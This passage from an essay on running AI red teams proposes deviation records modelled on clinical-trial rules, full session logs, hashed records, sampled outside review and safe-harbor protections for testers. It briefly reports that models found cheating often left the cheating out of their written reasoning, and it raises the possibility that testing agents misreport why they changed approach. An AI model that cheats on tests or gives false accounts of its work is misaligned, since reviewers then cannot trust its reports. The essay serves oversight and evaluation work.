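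A colleague warned Bach that experienced testers would resent the paperwork. Bach accepted that good testing doesn't strictly need this structure and recommended it for situations where accountability is especially important. Some of the exploratory testers Itkonen and Mäntylä studied also found that keeping a log interrupted their work. An AI red team can avoid most of this paperwork because software can record the prompts and answers, so the tester has to write only about changes of plan. Two entries of two minutes each would take just over 4 percent of a 90-minute session.

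*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, a post by the AI research group TAIRC, argues that rules need not make testing predictable. An organizer can fix the target, the testers' authority, the safety limits and the evidence to keep, and still let testers search as they like. A charter works in much the same way. It becomes a script only if the organizer writes one for every prompt, or if managers criticize testers for departing from it.

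Writing down every change won't capture all of a tester's skill. The retired pharmacist who could tell that a refusal "sounded unsure" might never explain how she knew, but her log would still show which refusals she pressed on and which she left alone. An organizer could give a beginner some of those refusals, ask him to predict her choices, and then show him what she did. If his predictions improved, he would have learned something from the log that she couldn't put into words.

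Bach's account covers one team and has no comparison group, so it can't show that sessions help people find more faults. AI red teams have tried some parts of a session separately. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote a short plan before each conversation in 2022, and Google DeepMind's STAR testers received an assignment and noted whether the model had broken some other rule. Adding a time limit and a debrief wouldn't be a big change.

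### Deviation records from medicine

Clinical trials have much stricter rules about departures from the protocol because a change of procedure can harm a patient or spoil the data. The good clinical practice guideline *E6(R3)* requires investigators to document every deviation and explain the important ones. It comes from ICH, an international body that harmonizes rules for medicines, and the US drug regulator announced it as final guidance in September 2025 (FDA, 2025).

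The FDA has also drafted definitions, which *FDA issues Draft Guidance on Handling Protocol Deviations in Clinical Trials* reproduces. A deviation is "any change, divergence, or departure" from the design or procedures in the protocol. It counts as important if it might significantly affect the reliability of the data or a participant's rights, safety or well-being. Taking a blood sample an hour late might be a minor deviation, but giving someone the wrong dose would be an important one.

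Red teams could use a similar threshold to limit paperwork. A change would be important if it altered what a reader could conclude from the result. Important changes would include switching to another topic or language, replacing the judge, skipping planned work, and stopping early on a manager's orders. Rewording a question wouldn't count, since the log already contains both versions. ICH also tells sponsors, the organizations responsible for trials, not to burden investigators unnecessarily.

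Under the ICH guideline, investigators should record observations when they make them, and any later correction must leave the original entry visible. Both rules would help red teams. A tester who writes up her reasons a week later may misremember a lucky guess as a clever hunch. Keeping the original entry visible would also stop a manager from quietly rewriting the plan to fit the results.

AI testers should adopt the guideline's practice of recording deviations, but not its restrictions on them. Under the guideline, investigators may depart from the protocol only to remove an immediate hazard to participants, and they should take steps to prevent important deviations from happening again. A red team that followed these rules would have sent the pharmacy tester back to combinations of medicines, and the spoon error might have reached customers.

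Similar advice already exists for some AI evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that people who refine an automated test document what they changed, why, how it affected the results, and which settings they discarded. *MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a record for every round of testing before a company uses a language model for high-stakes work, including rounds that end without a release. A team can then see whether colleagues tried and abandoned a similar setup in an earlier round. Both proposals concern more orderly work than red teaming, and neither includes evidence that the records lead to better decisions.

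AI agents that run tests could automatically record where they depart from the protocol and why, but a reviewer should check their explanations. AISI found that when models cheated, the cheating was often missing from their written reasoning. If an agent records that it changed approach to widen coverage, the reviewer should check whether its later attacks were more varied.

### Full logs and someone to read them

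A deviation record is a tester's own account, so somebody needs to be able to check it against a full log of every prompt and answer, the version of the system, its settings and the judge's decisions. A screenshot of a harmful answer can leave out earlier turns or retries. The International Network's guide also calls for labels that distinguish trial runs from final ones, which would stop a company from presenting the best of its trial runs as the official result.

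Publishing such logs could spread dangerous methods. Feffer and colleagues withheld their raw attacks, some of which had produced usable harmful instructions, and offered them on request to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. Under STREAM, a developer that omits sensitive details from a public report gives them to an independent third party, which then makes a statement for the report. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that researchers who withhold material list what is missing, give their reasons, explain how someone could get access, and say what would make them reconsider.

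TAIRC suggests that organizers could also publish sanitized examples, or a hash of a confidential file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice even a small edit changes it. If a company published the hash of its log on the day of a test, a reviewer who saw the log a year later could confirm that nobody had altered it since. The hash wouldn't show that the log was complete in the first place, and an attacker could still steal any confidential copy.

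Outside reviewers can't read every session in a large exercise, but they could read all those with a recorded change of plan and a random sample of the rest to look for unrecorded changes. If a fifth of the rest contained an unrecorded change, a sample of ten would include at least one such session about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The reviewers should choose the sample, since a company would be tempted to pick tidy sessions.

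Selective disclosure is harder to prevent when a company can hide whole sessions. The company could number each session before it starts and send the reviewer the list. If session 14 had no log, the reviewer would know to ask for it. The company could still hold unnumbered rehearsals, unless the reviewer also had access to records from the servers that ran the model. In clinical trials, ICH expects investigators and sponsors to make essential records available to regulators and auditors on request. Staufer and colleagues admit that even comprehensive reporting does not solve the problem of verification, which other fields handle through formal scrutiny and occasional lawsuits.

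Complete logs could also make testers cautious. A tester whose boss will read every failed attempt may avoid ideas that sound silly, even though such ideas sometimes work. None of these proposals includes a measurement of this effect, so it could be trivial or serious. The obvious precautions are to replace names with codes, keep the logs out of performance reviews and give the product team only the findings and what it needs to fix them. Bach's team had a rule that testers always got credit for testing, even outside a session. An AI red team could also give credit for failed attempts, which would give people a reason to record them.

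### Permission to test and a way to report pressure

Some tests leave no log because researchers were afraid to run them. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, received no response, and so did not attack them. They attacked only models with open weights and suitable licenses, plus one proprietary model they were authorized to use. Other researchers might have gone ahead without permission and risked losing their accounts or being sued.

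*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing systems, provided they act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing faults. The main difficulty is telling a good-faith tester from an attacker who claims to be one. Companies could have a university or another outside body approve researchers, but this would take time and might exclude people without an institution. Bug bounties and competitions already permit testing, usually of the systems and faults that a company has chosen. The unanswered requests to test closed models show that lack of permission can block research, but one case can't show how often this happens or how many faults a safe harbor would reveal.

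Employees and contractors usually have permission to test, but a manager can take it away. TAIRC recommends deciding beforehand who can stop an exercise, and whether testers may keep exploring a severe finding or must wait for approval. In the Chinese test of weather software, such a rule would have put on record who ordered the halt and why.

A boss's hint that the defenders ought to win won't appear on a form, because the boss would presumably read it and a junior tester would be foolish to write the hint down. Testers need a confidential way to tell the outside reviewer about pressure, and contracts that exempt such reports from non-disclosure agreements. Even then, a boss with six testers could probably guess who had complained. The reviewer could reduce this risk by privately asking every tester, after every exercise, whether anyone had tried to influence the result.
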